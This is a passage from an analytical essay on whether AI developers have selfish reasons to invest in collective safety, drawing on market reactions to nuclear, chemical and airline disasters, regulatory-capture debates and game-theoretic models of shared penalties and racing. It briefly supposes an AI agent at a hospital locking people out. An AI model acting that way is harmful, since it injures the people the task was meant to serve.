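Suppose B is listed on a stock exchange, with an α of zero and a β of 1.5. In the three days after the disaster, the market falls 2 percent and B's shares fall 5 percent. The market's decline accounts for 3 percentage points of B's fall, so B's abnormal return is −2 percent, and contagion has outweighed competition. If B's shares had fallen by only 1 percent, the abnormal return would be +2 percent. Investors would think B had gained from A's disaster, even though its share price fell.

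The result is a net figure, so a value near zero could mean either that nothing happened to B or that a large gain and a large loss cancelled out. It also measures investors' expectations, which may have been wrong.

### Power companies after Three Mile Island

*Intra-Industry Effects of the Accident at Three Mile Island* (Bowen, Castanias and Daley, 1983) studied 83 American electricity companies. Aktar (2005) summarises the results in *A Comparison of the Effects of the Chernobyl and Three Mile Island Nuclear Accidents*. Five weeks after the accident, the companies' shares had lost an average of 4 percent. The average loss was 6.6 percent for companies with at least 20 percent nuclear capacity and 6.9 percent for those with reactors from Babcock & Wilcox, which had built the reactor that failed. Investors apparently treated shared equipment as a sign of shared risk, much as American officials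 did with blowout preventers in 2010.

*The Effect of Three Mile Island on Utility Bond Risk Premia* (Barrett, Heuson and Kolb, 1986) examined the extra interest that investors demand for holding a risky bond. According to Aktar, this premium rose for all electricity companies, though much more for those with reactors. Even a company that had never owned a reactor therefore had to pay a little more to borrow.

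Chen, Linke and Zumwalt (1983), in *An Event-Time Analysis of the Three Mile Island Nuclear Accident*, instead judged the effect on other companies negligible. They compared the weekly returns of 17 companies that operated reactors with those of 28 that had no nuclear investments, from 60 weeks before the accident to 60 weeks after it. The cumulative abnormal returns of both groups stayed around zero. Only General Public Utilities, which owned the plant, suffered a lasting loss. Its cumulative abnormal return reached −121.6 percent after a year; the loss can exceed 100 percent because the figure is a sum of weekly percentages. *More on the Impact of the Three Mile Island Nuclear Accident* also warns that the method Bowen and colleagues used may mislead.

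Chen and colleagues then ran a second test, which allowed for changes in how risky the shares were. In this test, even the loss at General Public Utilities, which owned the wrecked reactor, was not statistically significant, although the company had cut its dividend and warned of bankruptcy. The test was therefore unlikely to detect harm to other companies.

The arithmetic supports this doubt. The second test looked for an average abnormal return over the whole period after the accident. A single fall of 6.6 percent, averaged over 61 weeks, is about 0.11 percent a week. The nuclear group's weekly returns typically varied by about 2 percent, so the average is uncertain by roughly a quarter of a percentage point. The second test would therefore have found nothing even if Bowen and colleagues were right about the first five weeks.

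Investors had good reason to expect new costs. Rust and Rothwell (1995), in *Optimal Response to Shift in Regulatory Regime*, treat the accident as the cause of a sudden and permanent increase in federal safety regulation of nuclear plants. State regulators also became less willing to let companies pass their operating costs on to customers.

### American power companies after Chernobyl

The Chernobyl accident is a harder test of contagion, because most American reactors had a different design and no American company was involved. Aktar calculated the abnormal returns of 99 American electricity companies over the three days in which the news reached investors. The groups below overlap, since one company could have a working reactor, another under construction and a dispute with regulators.

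| Companies | Number | Average abnormal return |
|---|---|---|
| No nuclear capacity | 37 | −0.2% |
| Less than 20 percent nuclear | 11 | −1.6% |
| 20 to 40 percent nuclear | 13 | −1.9% |
| More than 40 percent nuclear | 6 | −2.6% |
| Nuclear plant under construction | 27 | −4.5% |
| Already in trouble with regulators | 17 | −5.6% |
| All companies | 99 | −2.1% |

The loss for companies without reactors was too small to distinguish from zero. Aktar also estimated how much each characteristic mattered with the others held constant. Every additional 10 percentage points of nuclear capacity went with a loss of about 0.4 percent. A plant under construction went with a loss of about 2 percent, and existing trouble with regulators with about 2.4 percent. The number of people living near a company's reactors made no measurable difference, so investors were probably thinking more about regulators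 than about another accident.

This suggests that B would lose much less than a developer whom regulators already distrusted. But the companies "in trouble" included some that were arguing about electricity prices or who should pay for a new plant, so the figures are better evidence for the value of good relations with regulators than of being careful.

### Chemical companies after Bhopal

In December 1984 a gas leak from Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, killed about 4,000 people and injured about 200,000. *Environmental Disclosures, Regulatory Costs, and Changes in Firm Value* (Blacconiere and Patten, 1994) found that the shares of other chemical companies fell significantly after the leak. Companies that had written more about environmental matters in their financial reports before the leak lost less.

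Investors may have thought that those companies were better prepared for stricter rules. The companies may also have been better run in ways unrelated to their reports. If disclosure itself helped, the argument for collective safety is weaker, because B could protect its share price by publishing its own test results, which costs less than making A safer and doesn't help a competitor.

Kalra, Henderson and Raines (1995), in *Contagion Effects in the Chemical Industry Following the Bhopal Disaster*, also found contagion but described it as economically small. Later gains completely offset the initial losses of companies other than Union Carbide. Investors seem to have overreacted at first, or perhaps came to expect less regulation than they had feared.

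Congress tightened the law in 1986 when it amended Superfund, the American programme for cleaning up toxic waste sites. *Environmental Information and Market Reactions to Environmental Legislation* examines how share prices responded to that law rather than to the accident. Chemical companies with more exposure to clean-up costs lost more market value, and there was some evidence that those with fuller disclosures lost less. So one law can cost companies in the same industry very different amounts. The management scholars Michael Barnett and Andrew King found that contagion among American chemical companies weakened after they set up a joint safety programme.

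### Recalls and air crashes

Accidents in consumer markets are more common than nuclear accidents, so researchers can average over many of them. Jarrell and Peltzman (1985), in *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers*, studied drug and car recalls in the United States. They found that shareholders of the company issuing a recall lost far more than the cost of repairing or destroying the recalled products, and that shareholders of its competitors also lost money.

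Three years later Hoffer, Pruitt and Reilly re-examined the car recalls. They found little reliable evidence that a recall hurt the manufacturer's shares, let alone its competitors'. They did not test the results for drugs, but their paper shows that a loss spread thinly over many rivals can appear or disappear with fairly small changes in the data or method.

Air crashes make it easier to separate the two effects, because airlines compete directly on some routes but not on others. Competitors on the same routes should gain if passengers avoid only the airline that crashed, but every airline should lose if passengers become afraid of flying. Bosch, Eckard and Singal (1998), in *The Competitive Impact of Air Crashes*, found signs of both. Airlines that shared few routes with the crashed airline tended to lose. Those that shared many did better, and some of them gained.

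An average across all competitors could have hidden this completely. A company's safety record also only partly determines whether it gains, because an airline with an excellent record cannot pick up a rival's passengers if it doesn't fly the same routes.

### When contagion wins

Contagion is likely to outweigh any gain to rivals when people think the rivals have the same fault, or when customers cannot switch to another company in the industry. Both were true of nuclear power. In 1979 most American households had to buy electricity from their local company, so a careful company could not take customers from General Public Utilities. According to an investment survey that Aktar cites, oil shares rose after Chernobyl. Investors expected customers to leave nuclear power for another fuel rather than switch to a safer reactor.

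A company is more likely to gain from a rival's accident when the rival is clearly at fault and its customers still need the product. Waymo was in this position after Cruise's accident, and airlines often are after a competitor's crash.

AI agents are somewhere between the two. A hospital software supplier could probably replace A's model with B's in weeks, much faster than a power company could replace a reactor. But hospitals managed without such agents until recently, and could go back to employing more administrators. If investigators couldn't say why A's agent had locked people out, many hospitals might go back, because they couldn't tell whether B's agent was different.

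A careful developer might also gain employees. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that when recruits chose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he has asked them to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. He says those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. If he is right, an accident at A should help B hire, although Amodei has an interest in believing that caution benefits a company.

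The nuclear companies' losses were mostly between 2 and 7 percent of their share price, and the chemical companies recovered theirs. These losses matter, but a board might accept them rather than share its best safety methods with a competitor. It would probably be less willing to accept a halt to the technology. After Fukushima, Germany decided to close all its reactors by 2022, including those with no safety failures of their own.

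#### The break-in at Hugging Face

Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how OpenAI's failure in July 2026 affected its rivals' customers or valuations. The available evidence is about what people in the industry feared. Michele Catasta, the president of the coding company Replit, told Forlini for *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) that understanding the break-in was "existential to the success of the AI industry as a whole". Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published that September, that every frontier developer should act as if the incident had happened to it. Neither man reported losing any business.

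An event study would be difficult. Anthropic was still preparing to go public that September. Google and Microsoft are listed, but their share prices depend on many things besides AI. The event date is also hard to choose, because investors heard of the attack several days before they knew that OpenAI was responsible. After Meta and Anthropic disclosed incidents of their own, fewer uninvolved rivals were left to study.

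Data on customers would be more useful. Some services pass requests to several developers' models and record which ones people choose. Researchers could use these records to see whether customers left OpenAI after its admission and, if so, whether they went to another developer or stopped using agents. Prices and new models also affect these choices, so the researchers would need to compare customers who were similar in other respects.

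### How a careful company can gain from regulation

A new rule costs B money, but it may cost B's competitors more. A company can profit from something that raises its own costs if it hurts competitors badly enough, a strategy Salop and Scheffman (1983) called *raising rivals' costs*. Regulation can raise rivals' costs in two ways.

The first depends on a company's size. Suppose a new law requires audits and safety reports that cost every developer $40 million a year. That is 0.5 percent of revenue for B, if B has annual revenue of $8 billion, but 50 percent for a start-up with revenue of $80 million. The start-up might close or sell itself to B.

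The second depends on how careful a company already is. If a law requires every company to do the four extra months of testing that B already does, B's costs don't rise, and A loses the head start it gained by skipping that testing. This is what regulation is meant to do, and it would help a careful company whether it is small or large.

The gain disappears if the rule doesn't resemble what B already does. The drilling halt of 2010 applied even to oil companies with good procedures. Legislators who want to look tough after several hundred deaths might likewise make B wait a year for approval, whatever testing it had done.

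Premise 3 therefore depends on what the law requires. If B expects a halt or a long wait for approval, it has a reason to prevent A's accident. But if it expects a law that makes its own practices the legal minimum, the accident might even help its business. B would then have good reason to pay lobbyists to help write that law, and less reason to spend money on A's safety.

### The dispute over AI leaders who ask for rules

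On November 30, 2026, several of the most powerful people in AI called for limits on their own industry, though they did not all ask for the same thing. *AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) presents this as a reversal of the usual relationship between business and government.

Amodei proposed legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and control over the pace of frontier development. Under the plan, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. *AI: Pacing 2.0* (Parekh, 2026) explains that the government could also stop a company from training a model whose abilities had outgrown its safeguards, even without an imminent danger. Parekh considers this close to requiring a licence to train, and the most far-reaching idea in the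 essay.

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI called for shared limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, which developers would raise only as they proved their safeguards. Unlike Amodei, they named no role for government and no means of enforcement, as Parekh points out. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the British prime minister's call for a global pact to keep AI under human control. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI business, said in an interview that week that there was "no path forward without regulation".

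David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan *regulatory capture*, meaning regulation that ends up serving the companies it is supposed to control. Stigler made the classic argument in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often seek regulation because it keeps competitors out. In Sacks's version, big laboratories could absorb the fixed costs of regulation but makers of small custom models could not.

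How far this applies depends on whom the law would cover. Amodei's plan is about frontier models, which a start-up training a small model from scratch would not be developing. But a start-up that adapted a large open model for hospitals might have had to comply with July's version of the FRONTIER Act, so Sacks's concern has some basis in real drafts. VandeHei and Allen give safety advocates' usual reply, that people can download small models and remove most of their safeguards. Exempting small models would protect small companies but leave that danger in place.

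*David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reports that Sacks also asked in September why AI companies need the government's permission to slow down. A company doesn't need permission to slow down alone, but Amodei answers that it can't make its competitors do the same: "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law." He also wrote in September that some kinds of coordination between developers would need government support for legal reasons. Competition law, which restricts agreements between rivals, is probably one of those reasons.

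Other critics want regulation but do not want AI companies to write it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous. But he observes that when Amodei proposed slowing the race, his company, Anthropic, was winning it and was telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, calls Trump a fool for saying that AI needs no regulation, but does not want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. For these critics, the risk of capture is a reason for legislators to write the rules themselves, whereas Sacks treats it as a reason to reject the plan.

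### What evidence would settle it

A company that feared AI and one that wanted to shut out competitors would both ask for binding rules, so the request alone is weak evidence of either motive. The details of the proposal are better evidence.

A company seeking protection would probably want a federal law that overrides stricter state laws and shields companies that comply from lawsuits. According to Parekh, Amodei instead wants federal law to leave states free to go further in most areas, and wants companies to remain liable even if they comply. Both positions would expose Anthropic to more costs, which makes them hard to explain as regulatory capture.

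The effect of rules on pace is less clear. A rule that stops any model above a certain level of ability unless its safeguards are good enough affects the leader first and gives others time to catch up. But a fixed wait for everyone could preserve the existing order. If Anthropic is three months ahead and every developer has to wait three months between models, Anthropic might still be three months ahead. Amodei's plan contains both kinds of rule.

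A company's actions before any law requires them are also evidence. Anthropic has let outside evaluators work inside the company, and it recently delayed the start of training for its next model by six weeks. It also waits before using a new model to develop the next one, but only for 14 days, according to Parekh, while Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90. A sincere company afraid of falling behind might do this, but so might one that wanted a reputation for caution without giving up much. Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission, but outsiders would need figures to judge how much.

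The timing of Amodei's requests counts against the simplest version of the capture argument. He asked a Senate committee for regulation in July 2023, long before Anthropic was leading the race. He called for rules stronger than transparency laws in June 2026, a month before the break-in at Hugging Face, so he was not just reacting to a rival's accident. If Anthropic lost its lead and still supported the same rules, that would be better evidence of sincerity than anything it can say while ahead.

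Legislators and journalists could also compare what companies say in public with the amendments they ask for in private. A developer that praises licensing but lobbies for a test only it can pass is seeking an advantage. This comparison is harder to make for OpenAI until it says which binding rules it would accept.

When more AI companies are publicly traded, researchers could run an event study on AI law, as they did with Superfund. Congress might unexpectedly pass a strict bill, for example. If the largest developers' shares then rose relative to the market while small developers' shares fell, investors would be expecting the law to protect the largest developers. If the largest developers' shares fell too, their shareholders would be treating the rules as a cost.

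## How a penalty shared by all developers changes the incentive to be safe

Suppose company B's board expects to lose money if A has a disaster. According to premise 4, B will then spend on collective safety beforehand, but it could instead spend the money on making its own agent safer, or keep it. The most profitable choice depends on who would bear the penalty, and the same penalty can make one kind of safety work profitable and the other worthless.

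### Two kinds of safety work

Let N be the number of developers. A developer that causes a catastrophe bears an individual penalty, F. Every developer, including the one responsible, also bears a shared penalty, R, which is its losses from distrust and new rules minus its gains from any new customers. A piece of safety work lowers one developer's yearly chance of causing a catastrophe by d.

If B does this work on its own models at a cost of c, it becomes less likely to pay either penalty. The work pays if

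**d × (F + R) > c**

If B instead gives a safety method to its rivals at a total cost of k, each of the N − 1 rivals becomes less likely to cause a catastrophe for which B would have to pay R. Giving it away pays if

**(N − 1) × d × R > k**

F does not appear in the second condition. However heavily the law would punish A, the punishment gives B no reason to help A.

Suppose four developers each have a 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in any year. One of them, B, can spend $100 million a year either on its own safety, which cuts its chance to 1 percent, or on helping its three rivals, which cuts each rival's chance to 1 percent. Helping three companies can cost as little as helping one because test suites and software are cheap to copy.

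If a catastrophe costs every developer $5 billion, B's own safety work saves it an average of $50 million a year, which is half of what the work costs. Sharing the method saves B $150 million a year and is worth doing. If the developer that caused the catastrophe bears the whole $20 billion instead, B's own safety work saves it $200 million a year, twice what the work costs, but sharing the method saves it nothing. B could still try to sell the method, which would be worth $200 million a year to each rival, but this would work only if B could stop rivals from copying it.

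These figures assume the shared penalty is certain. If a catastrophe has a 50 percent chance of leading to binding law, and such a law has a 60 percent chance of reaching every developer, the shared penalty follows only 30 percent of catastrophes. Sharing then saves B $45 million, less than half its cost. If B would also win customers worth $1 billion whenever the law did not reach it, the saving falls to $24 million. Doubts about premises 1 to 3 therefore compound, and moderate doubt about each can make premise 4 fail.

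The numbers are invented, and the model makes some strong assumptions. It treats the risks as small and independent, so that B can add them up. For four risks of 2 percent, this gives 8 percent, close to the 7.8 percent chance of at least one catastrophe. But sharing could make the risks less independent. If all four developers adopt a test suite with a blind spot, they may all miss the same fault. The model also assumes that the companies are risk-neutral, so they value a 1 percent chance of losing $5 billion at exactly $50 million. A frightened board would pay more to avoid that risk. Finally, the model assumes that rivals use the method to become safer, but A might use it to release its next agent four months earlier at the same level of risk.

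### Why each developer might wait for another

When the penalty is entirely shared, all four developers would gain if each did safety work. Each would pay $100 million and save $200 million from the work at all four companies. But a developer that stopped would pay nothing and still save $150 million from the other three's work. This is *free-riding*, and here it creates a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by not cooperating, whatever the others do, even though all would be better off if everyone cooperated.

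Sharing a method has a milder form of the same problem. B gains $50 million a year after costs by giving its method away, but if company C gives away an equally good one first, B gains $150 million without spending anything, so each might wait for the other.

Companies that deal with one another for years have a better chance of escaping this. As Askell and colleagues point out, players in a repeated game can reward cooperation and retaliate when it stops. If the four developers agree to do their own safety work for as long as everyone does, a company that cheats gains $50 million in the first year but loses $100 million in every year after the others find out, which should deter most boards. But cheating is hard to detect, because rivals can't easily see how thoroughly B tested the products it releases.

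Expecting help from others can also make everyone worse off. *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests* (2026) includes a game in which two players each pay for a protective measure, and one success protects both. Research into controlling AI agents may be similar, if one laboratory's solution would work for every laboratory. Suppose protection is worth $200 million to each player, and each player's measure costs $200 million times the square of its chance of success. If the players count on each other, each chooses a one-in-three chance of success and nets about $89 million. If each expects no help, each chooses a one-in-two chance and nets $100 million. They do better expecting no help because neither leaves the work to the other, though the result reverses when protection is cheap relative to its value.

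### When one company's care encourages another's

A company sometimes has more reason to be careful if others are careful too. Kunreuther and Heal (2003) studied this in *Interdependent Security*, using airline baggage as an example. In December 1988 a bomb destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie in Scotland. The bomb was in a bag checked in at Malta with another airline, and nobody inspected it at Frankfurt or London, where it changed planes. An airline could therefore screen all its own passengers' bags and still lose a plane to a bomb in a bag transferred from a less careful airline.

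In Kunreuther and Heal's numerical example, two airlines decide whether to screen bags. Screening costs 185, and a bomb would cost an airline 1,000. An airline that does not screen has a 20 percent chance of suffering a bomb from its own passengers' bags and a 10 percent chance of transferring a bomb to the other airline. The numbers are meant to make the arithmetic easy, not to be realistic. The table gives one airline's expected cost.

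| | The other airline screens | The other airline does not |
|---|---|---|
| Screen | 185 | 285 |
| Do not screen | 200 | 280 |

Screening bags is cheaper for an airline than not screening only if the other airline screens too. A plane can be destroyed only once, so an airline gets less for its money by removing the danger in its own bags if somebody else's bag may blow up the plane anyway. It is stable for both airlines to screen or for neither to, but both would prefer that they both screen.

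An industry in the worse outcome might escape it through *tipping*, in which a few companies change their behaviour and the rest then find it worthwhile to follow. A change in what companies believe about each other could be enough. Askell and colleagues list trust, meaning confidence that others will cooperate, as one of five factors that make cooperation more likely. In the airline example, screening is the better choice for an airline that is more than 25 percent sure the other will screen. A small penalty would also work. With a fine of slightly more than 5 for not screening, an airline would do better to screen whatever the other airline did.

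The four-developer example suggests that AI safety might not tip this easily. Suppose only the first catastrophe brings the $5 billion penalty, so that B, like a plane, can be hit only once. B's own safety work then saves it about $47 million a year if its rivals have done no such work and $48.5 million if they have. A difference that small would hardly ever change B's decision. The rivals' safety work would matter much more if the risks were large. If each rival had a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, B's own work would save it only about $26 million, because B would probably soon pay the penalty for a rival's failure anyway.

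*Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) shows how much the incentive to be safe depends on whether risks add up. Two players each decide whether to let AI improve itself. A player that does so gains 1 but creates a risk with an expected loss of r for each player. Suppose the two risks add up. If r is 1/4, both players are better off if both go ahead. If r is 3/4, each gains by going ahead whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if neither had, which is the prisoner's dilemma. If r is 3/2, neither wants to go ahead, even alone.

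If the second project adds no danger to the first, the last case changes. With r at 3/2, a player holds back if the other does, but goes ahead if the other already has, because holding back would then give up the gain without avoiding the danger. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all cooperate. It is easier to solve than a prisoner's dilemma because players who trust each other have no reason to cheat. Developers who say they would be careful if their rivals were are describing a stag hunt. They may be right, but only if one reckless company does about as much harm as several.

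In a second paper, *Interdependent Security*, Heal and Kunreuther (2004) looked for the smallest group of companies that could tip all the others into investing, and proved that this group is also the cheapest to persuade. But they found that tipping is impossible when the investment is research that benefits everybody. As more companies pay for such research, the rest can get more of it for free, so a company that persuades others to invest has less reason to invest itself. A few large developers might therefore tip the others into adopting a common testing standard, but they could not tip them into paying for shared research.

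*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) applies the airline argument to banks and other firms that use AI agents. A firm with weak protection raises the risk for other firms, so firms that decide separately spend too little on security. Rule-makers can set a rule for the whole industry without knowing which firm is weak, which is an advantage when attacks spread as quickly as they do between computers.

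### A reputation in common

The economist Jean Tirole's 1996 theory of collective reputation helps explain reputational spillover. When outsiders can see each member's record only imperfectly, they judge that member partly by how the group behaved in the past. New members can therefore suffer for what earlier members did, even long after those members have left.

An AI company founded a year after the hospital disaster could be in that position. Hospitals might refuse its agent because of what A's agent did, even though the company had no chance to prevent the disaster. The loss of trust could also make everyone less careful. If hospitals don't believe any agent is safe, they won't pay B extra for four more months of testing, and B may stop doing that testing. In the model, a bad reputation lowers what B gains from its safety work when the industry most needs that work.

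Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that this problem is worst for rare catastrophes. Customers notice when a chatbot often makes things up, so a developer that fixes the fault gains sales. But they can't tell a developer with a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster from one with a 2 percent chance, so a careless developer can benefit from the reputation its careful rivals have earned.

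A group can respond by policing its members, as American chemical companies tried to do with their Responsible Care programme. According to *Banks' Reputation Commons*, researchers tend to expect such efforts to fail because competitors don't want to cooperate, some members will cheat, and a few may use the scheme to shut out the rest. In the laboratory experiment in *Sustaining Group Reputation*, people traded with strangers and knew only which group each stranger belonged to. When members of a group could share information about one another's dealings, the group's past, good or bad, had more influence on what happened next. Openness among developers might likewise help protect a good reputation but do little to repair a bad one.

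If B instead protects itself by publishing its own test results, it has more reason to be careful, because customers can reward it for being safe. But a company that everyone knows is safe has little selfish reason to make its rivals safe too.

### Races

The example so far assumes that B cares about how much money it makes. If B cared only about its position relative to its rivals, a penalty that fell equally on everyone would not matter to it, because B would be as far ahead or behind after all four companies lost $5 billion each as it was before. If the penalty fell on A alone, A's $20 billion loss would improve B's position, so B would want to keep its safety methods to itself. No company is quite like this, but one that believes the leader will win nearly everything may come close, as Tan assumes.

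Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) is an early and influential model of developers who trade safety for speed. When one developer spends less on safety, it moves faster, which gives its rivals a reason to cut their own safety spending to keep up. As Askell and colleagues summarise it, the leader takes more risks when it has a close competitor. A company that is hostile to a particular rival will also accept more danger to stop that rival from winning. Neither effect depends much on what regulators do after a disaster. To weaken them, a government would have to change what companies gain by coming first.

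Yet a shared penalty can slow a race if it is large enough to wipe out the profits the companies are racing for. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that care only about profit. Each can change the speed of its development at any time, while safety research advances at a slower, fixed speed. The further the leading company gets ahead of safety research, the more likely a disaster becomes. A disaster permanently ends both companies' profits, with no additional penalty for the company that caused it.

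The outcome depends on how dangerous it is to race. Let α be the rate at which a company's profit grows with its own capability, β the rate at which it shrinks with its rival's, and g the speed of safety research as a fraction of the companies' top speed. The companies can sustain a safe pace if the danger is at least

**(1 − g) × (α − β)**

and all-out racing remains stable as long as the danger is no more than

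**(1 − g) × α**

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the two limits are 0.5 and 1. When the danger is below 0.5, the companies race because the extra profit is worth a little danger. Above 1, it is no longer stable for both to race, because a company does better by slowing down for a while even if its rival does not. Between the limits, either outcome is possible. In an example where the danger is 0.9, a company with a small lead faces a rival that always races. The company would earn 0.3448 by racing and 0.3396 by slowing down until the rival caught up. It would prefer that both go slowly, but it races because it expects its rival to race.

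This result is more encouraging for premise 4 than Tan's, mainly because these companies earn profits throughout and would lose them all in a disaster. In the model, if safety research went at 90 percent of top speed instead of half, the limits would fall to 0.1 and 0.2, so much smaller dangers would be enough to make restraint possible. Fudenberg and Koh treat this speed as fixed, but developers could presumably raise it by sharing methods, which would be a further benefit of collective safety.

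The model assumes that the penalty is losing all future profits, which is far worse than having to hire auditors or wait a year for approval. It therefore fits a company that fears a permanent halt to the technology, or something worse, much better than one that expects an ordinary law.

Secrecy also makes restraint harder. Developers use their newest models internally before releasing them, so a developer may learn only months later that a rival has sped up. By then the rival has a lead that the developer cannot take away. When the danger is between the two limits, developers may keep to a safe pace only if this delay is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside companies could shorten the delay.

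*Racing to Ruin*, an earlier paper by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), shows that more openness is not always better. It begins with an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Someone asked Demis Hassabis whether he would favour a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too, and he said, "I think so." Dario Amodei agreed, but said that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. In the paper's model, a company that stops can never start again, and each company is unsure whether its rival is the kind that would ever stop. Both race until disaster comes if trust is low, but two reasonable companies almost always stop if it is high.

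At intermediate levels of trust, the companies may either stop or carry on, and openness can make them less likely to stop. Each company would prefer to stop second, after seeing that the other has stopped. If news travels a little faster, a company loses less by waiting for proof, so two companies that would have stopped immediately may both carry on and wait. Stopping first becomes safe only when news travels very fast. Shortening the reporting delay by a few months might therefore do less good than supporters expect, although in the model where companies slow down gradually, a shorter delay never makes restraint harder.

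### What a company can lose, and when

Lawyers call a company *judgment-proof* when it could not pay the damages it owes. Such a company has less reason to take care, and Trout cites studies of environmental damage that found strong evidence of this. As a partial exception, a company close to bankruptcy may spend freely on safety, because money it doesn't spend would go to its victims anyway if there were an accident. This matters little when the chance of an accident is very small.

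Suppose each of the four developers could lose at most $8 billion. The $20 billion penalty on the developer that caused the catastrophe would then cost it only $8 billion, so a developer's own safety work would save it $80 million a year instead of $200 million and would no longer be worth its cost. A shared penalty of $5 billion each would be unaffected, because every developer could pay its part. Spreading a large loss therefore keeps the incentive to share methods but does not restore the incentive to be careful.

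Raising a developer's own penalty beyond $8 billion would not help, because the developer could not pay more than that. *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (Tsalidis, 2026) is a model bill for state legislators, offered on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI. It would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, so victims would not have to prove carelessness. A developer would then be more likely to have to pay, but the bill would not increase how much the developer could pay.

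Under Friedman's proposed statute, the three rivals would pay the $12 billion that the culprit could not, or $4 billion each. Sharing a safety method would then save B $120 million a year, more than sharing would cost it. Companies might take more risks if their rivals had to cover the damage, so Friedman would normally make the culprit spend everything it has first. Friedman adds that rivals who fear such recklessness will watch one another more closely.

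Dividing the excess by riskiness should reward B for being careful, but the measures Friedman suggests, such as computing power, number of parameters and AI revenue, reflect a company's size. B's four extra months of testing would not reduce its bill unless the formula also included a measure of care, which would be much harder to define.

A disaster can cost more than a whole industry can pay. Friedman cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Sharing the penalty helps when one developer couldn't pay for the damage but all of them together could. Once the damage exceeds what they can pay together, neither an individual nor a shared penalty can grow any further.

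The timing of the penalty also matters. If a shared method takes five years to make rivals safer, and B discounts future money by 15 percent a year, the $150 million that sharing saves is worth only about $75 million today. Sharing then no longer pays, even if the law is certain. Trout notes that many AI companies run at a large loss and must grow quickly to keep their investors, so falling behind is a more immediate threat than a catastrophe that may never come. Their founders also tend to be optimistic. The developer that moves fastest may be the one that most underestimates the danger, and a penalty can't deter a company that considers the disaster impossible.

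Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, would require developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through an insurer they own jointly. Developers would pay premiums every year, which turns a distant penalty into a present cost. Trout doubts that Friedman's scheme would be enough without this, because American nuclear operators have had to share the cost of a major accident since the 1970s and still did not organise effective joint inspections until after a major accident. But Trout estimates that commercial insurers could cover at most about $20 billion, and an insurer can reward B for being careful only if it can tell that B is careful.

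### The mix that supports both kinds of work

In the four-developer example, both kinds of safety work pay only if a developer that causes a catastrophe expects to lose more than $10 billion in all and each of the others expects to lose more than about $3.3 billion. The table compares several combinations of these losses with the $100 million cost of either kind of work.

| Penalty after a catastrophe | Own safety work saves B | Sharing saves B | What pays |
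|---|---|---|---|
| $5 billion for every developer | $50 million | $150 million | Sharing |
| $20 billion for the culprit | $200 million | Nothing | Own safety work |
| $7 billion for the culprit, plus $4 billion for every developer | $110 million | $120 million | Both |
| The same, but the shared part comes only 30 percent of the time | $82 million | $36 million | Neither |
| $7 billion for the culprit, plus a 30 percent chance of $12 billion for every developer | $106 million | $108 million | Both |

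The best arrangement is therefore a heavy penalty on the developer that caused the harm, together with a substantial one shared by all developers. This might mean strict liability for the first, and a real prospect that the others would have to stop selling similar products until they could show that those products were safe. The responsible developer's own penalty also depends on investigators finding out whose AI caused the harm. After Lockerbie, forensic experts needed many months to trace one suitcase. A's expected penalty shrinks in proportion to the chance that investigators never trace the hospital disaster to A, but regulators can impose a rule on everyone without identifying the culprit.

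Legislators would find it hard to keep this balance, because B will argue that it is unfair to apply the new rules to a company with good safety practices, and most people would probably agree. An exemption would give every developer a strong reason to adopt those practices. But once B had earned it, a disaster at A would place no burden on B, and B would have no further reason to help A avoid one. A government that wants B to share its safety methods would have to leave B with part of the burden, or make sharing a condition of the exemption.

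The second option seems better. If B could escape a $4 billion burden only by giving its rivals the methods it uses itself, it would not have to guess how much safer those methods would make them. This would still work only if B believed, before any disaster, that the burden was coming. A developer that expects only a law like SB 53, which mostly requires what careful companies already do, faces a shared penalty close to zero. On the model's assumptions, that developer has no selfish reason to pay for anyone's safety but its own.

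## Industry safety programmes and the sharing of incidents

American chemical companies knew in the 1980s that they would all be penalised for one company's accident. After the Bhopal disaster of December 1984, investors and the public turned against the whole industry. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) quotes Dave Buzelli, then a vice president of Dow Chemical, as saying that even an outstanding safety record would not protect a company, because "if another company had an accident, all of us would be hurt". Under premise 4, company B would reason in the same way. The chemical companies set up a joint safety programme, Responsible Care, but only in October 1989, nearly five years after the disaster.

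### Responsible Care

Andrew King, Michael Lenox and Michael Barnett described the companies' problem in 2002 as a *reputation commons*. A commons is a resource that many people use and nobody owns, such as a fishing ground. A crew that overfishes keeps its whole catch, but leaves fewer fish for everyone. A chemical company that neglects safety likewise keeps the money it saves, but its accidents reduce the trust that all the companies depend on, which happens only because outsiders can't tell the companies apart.

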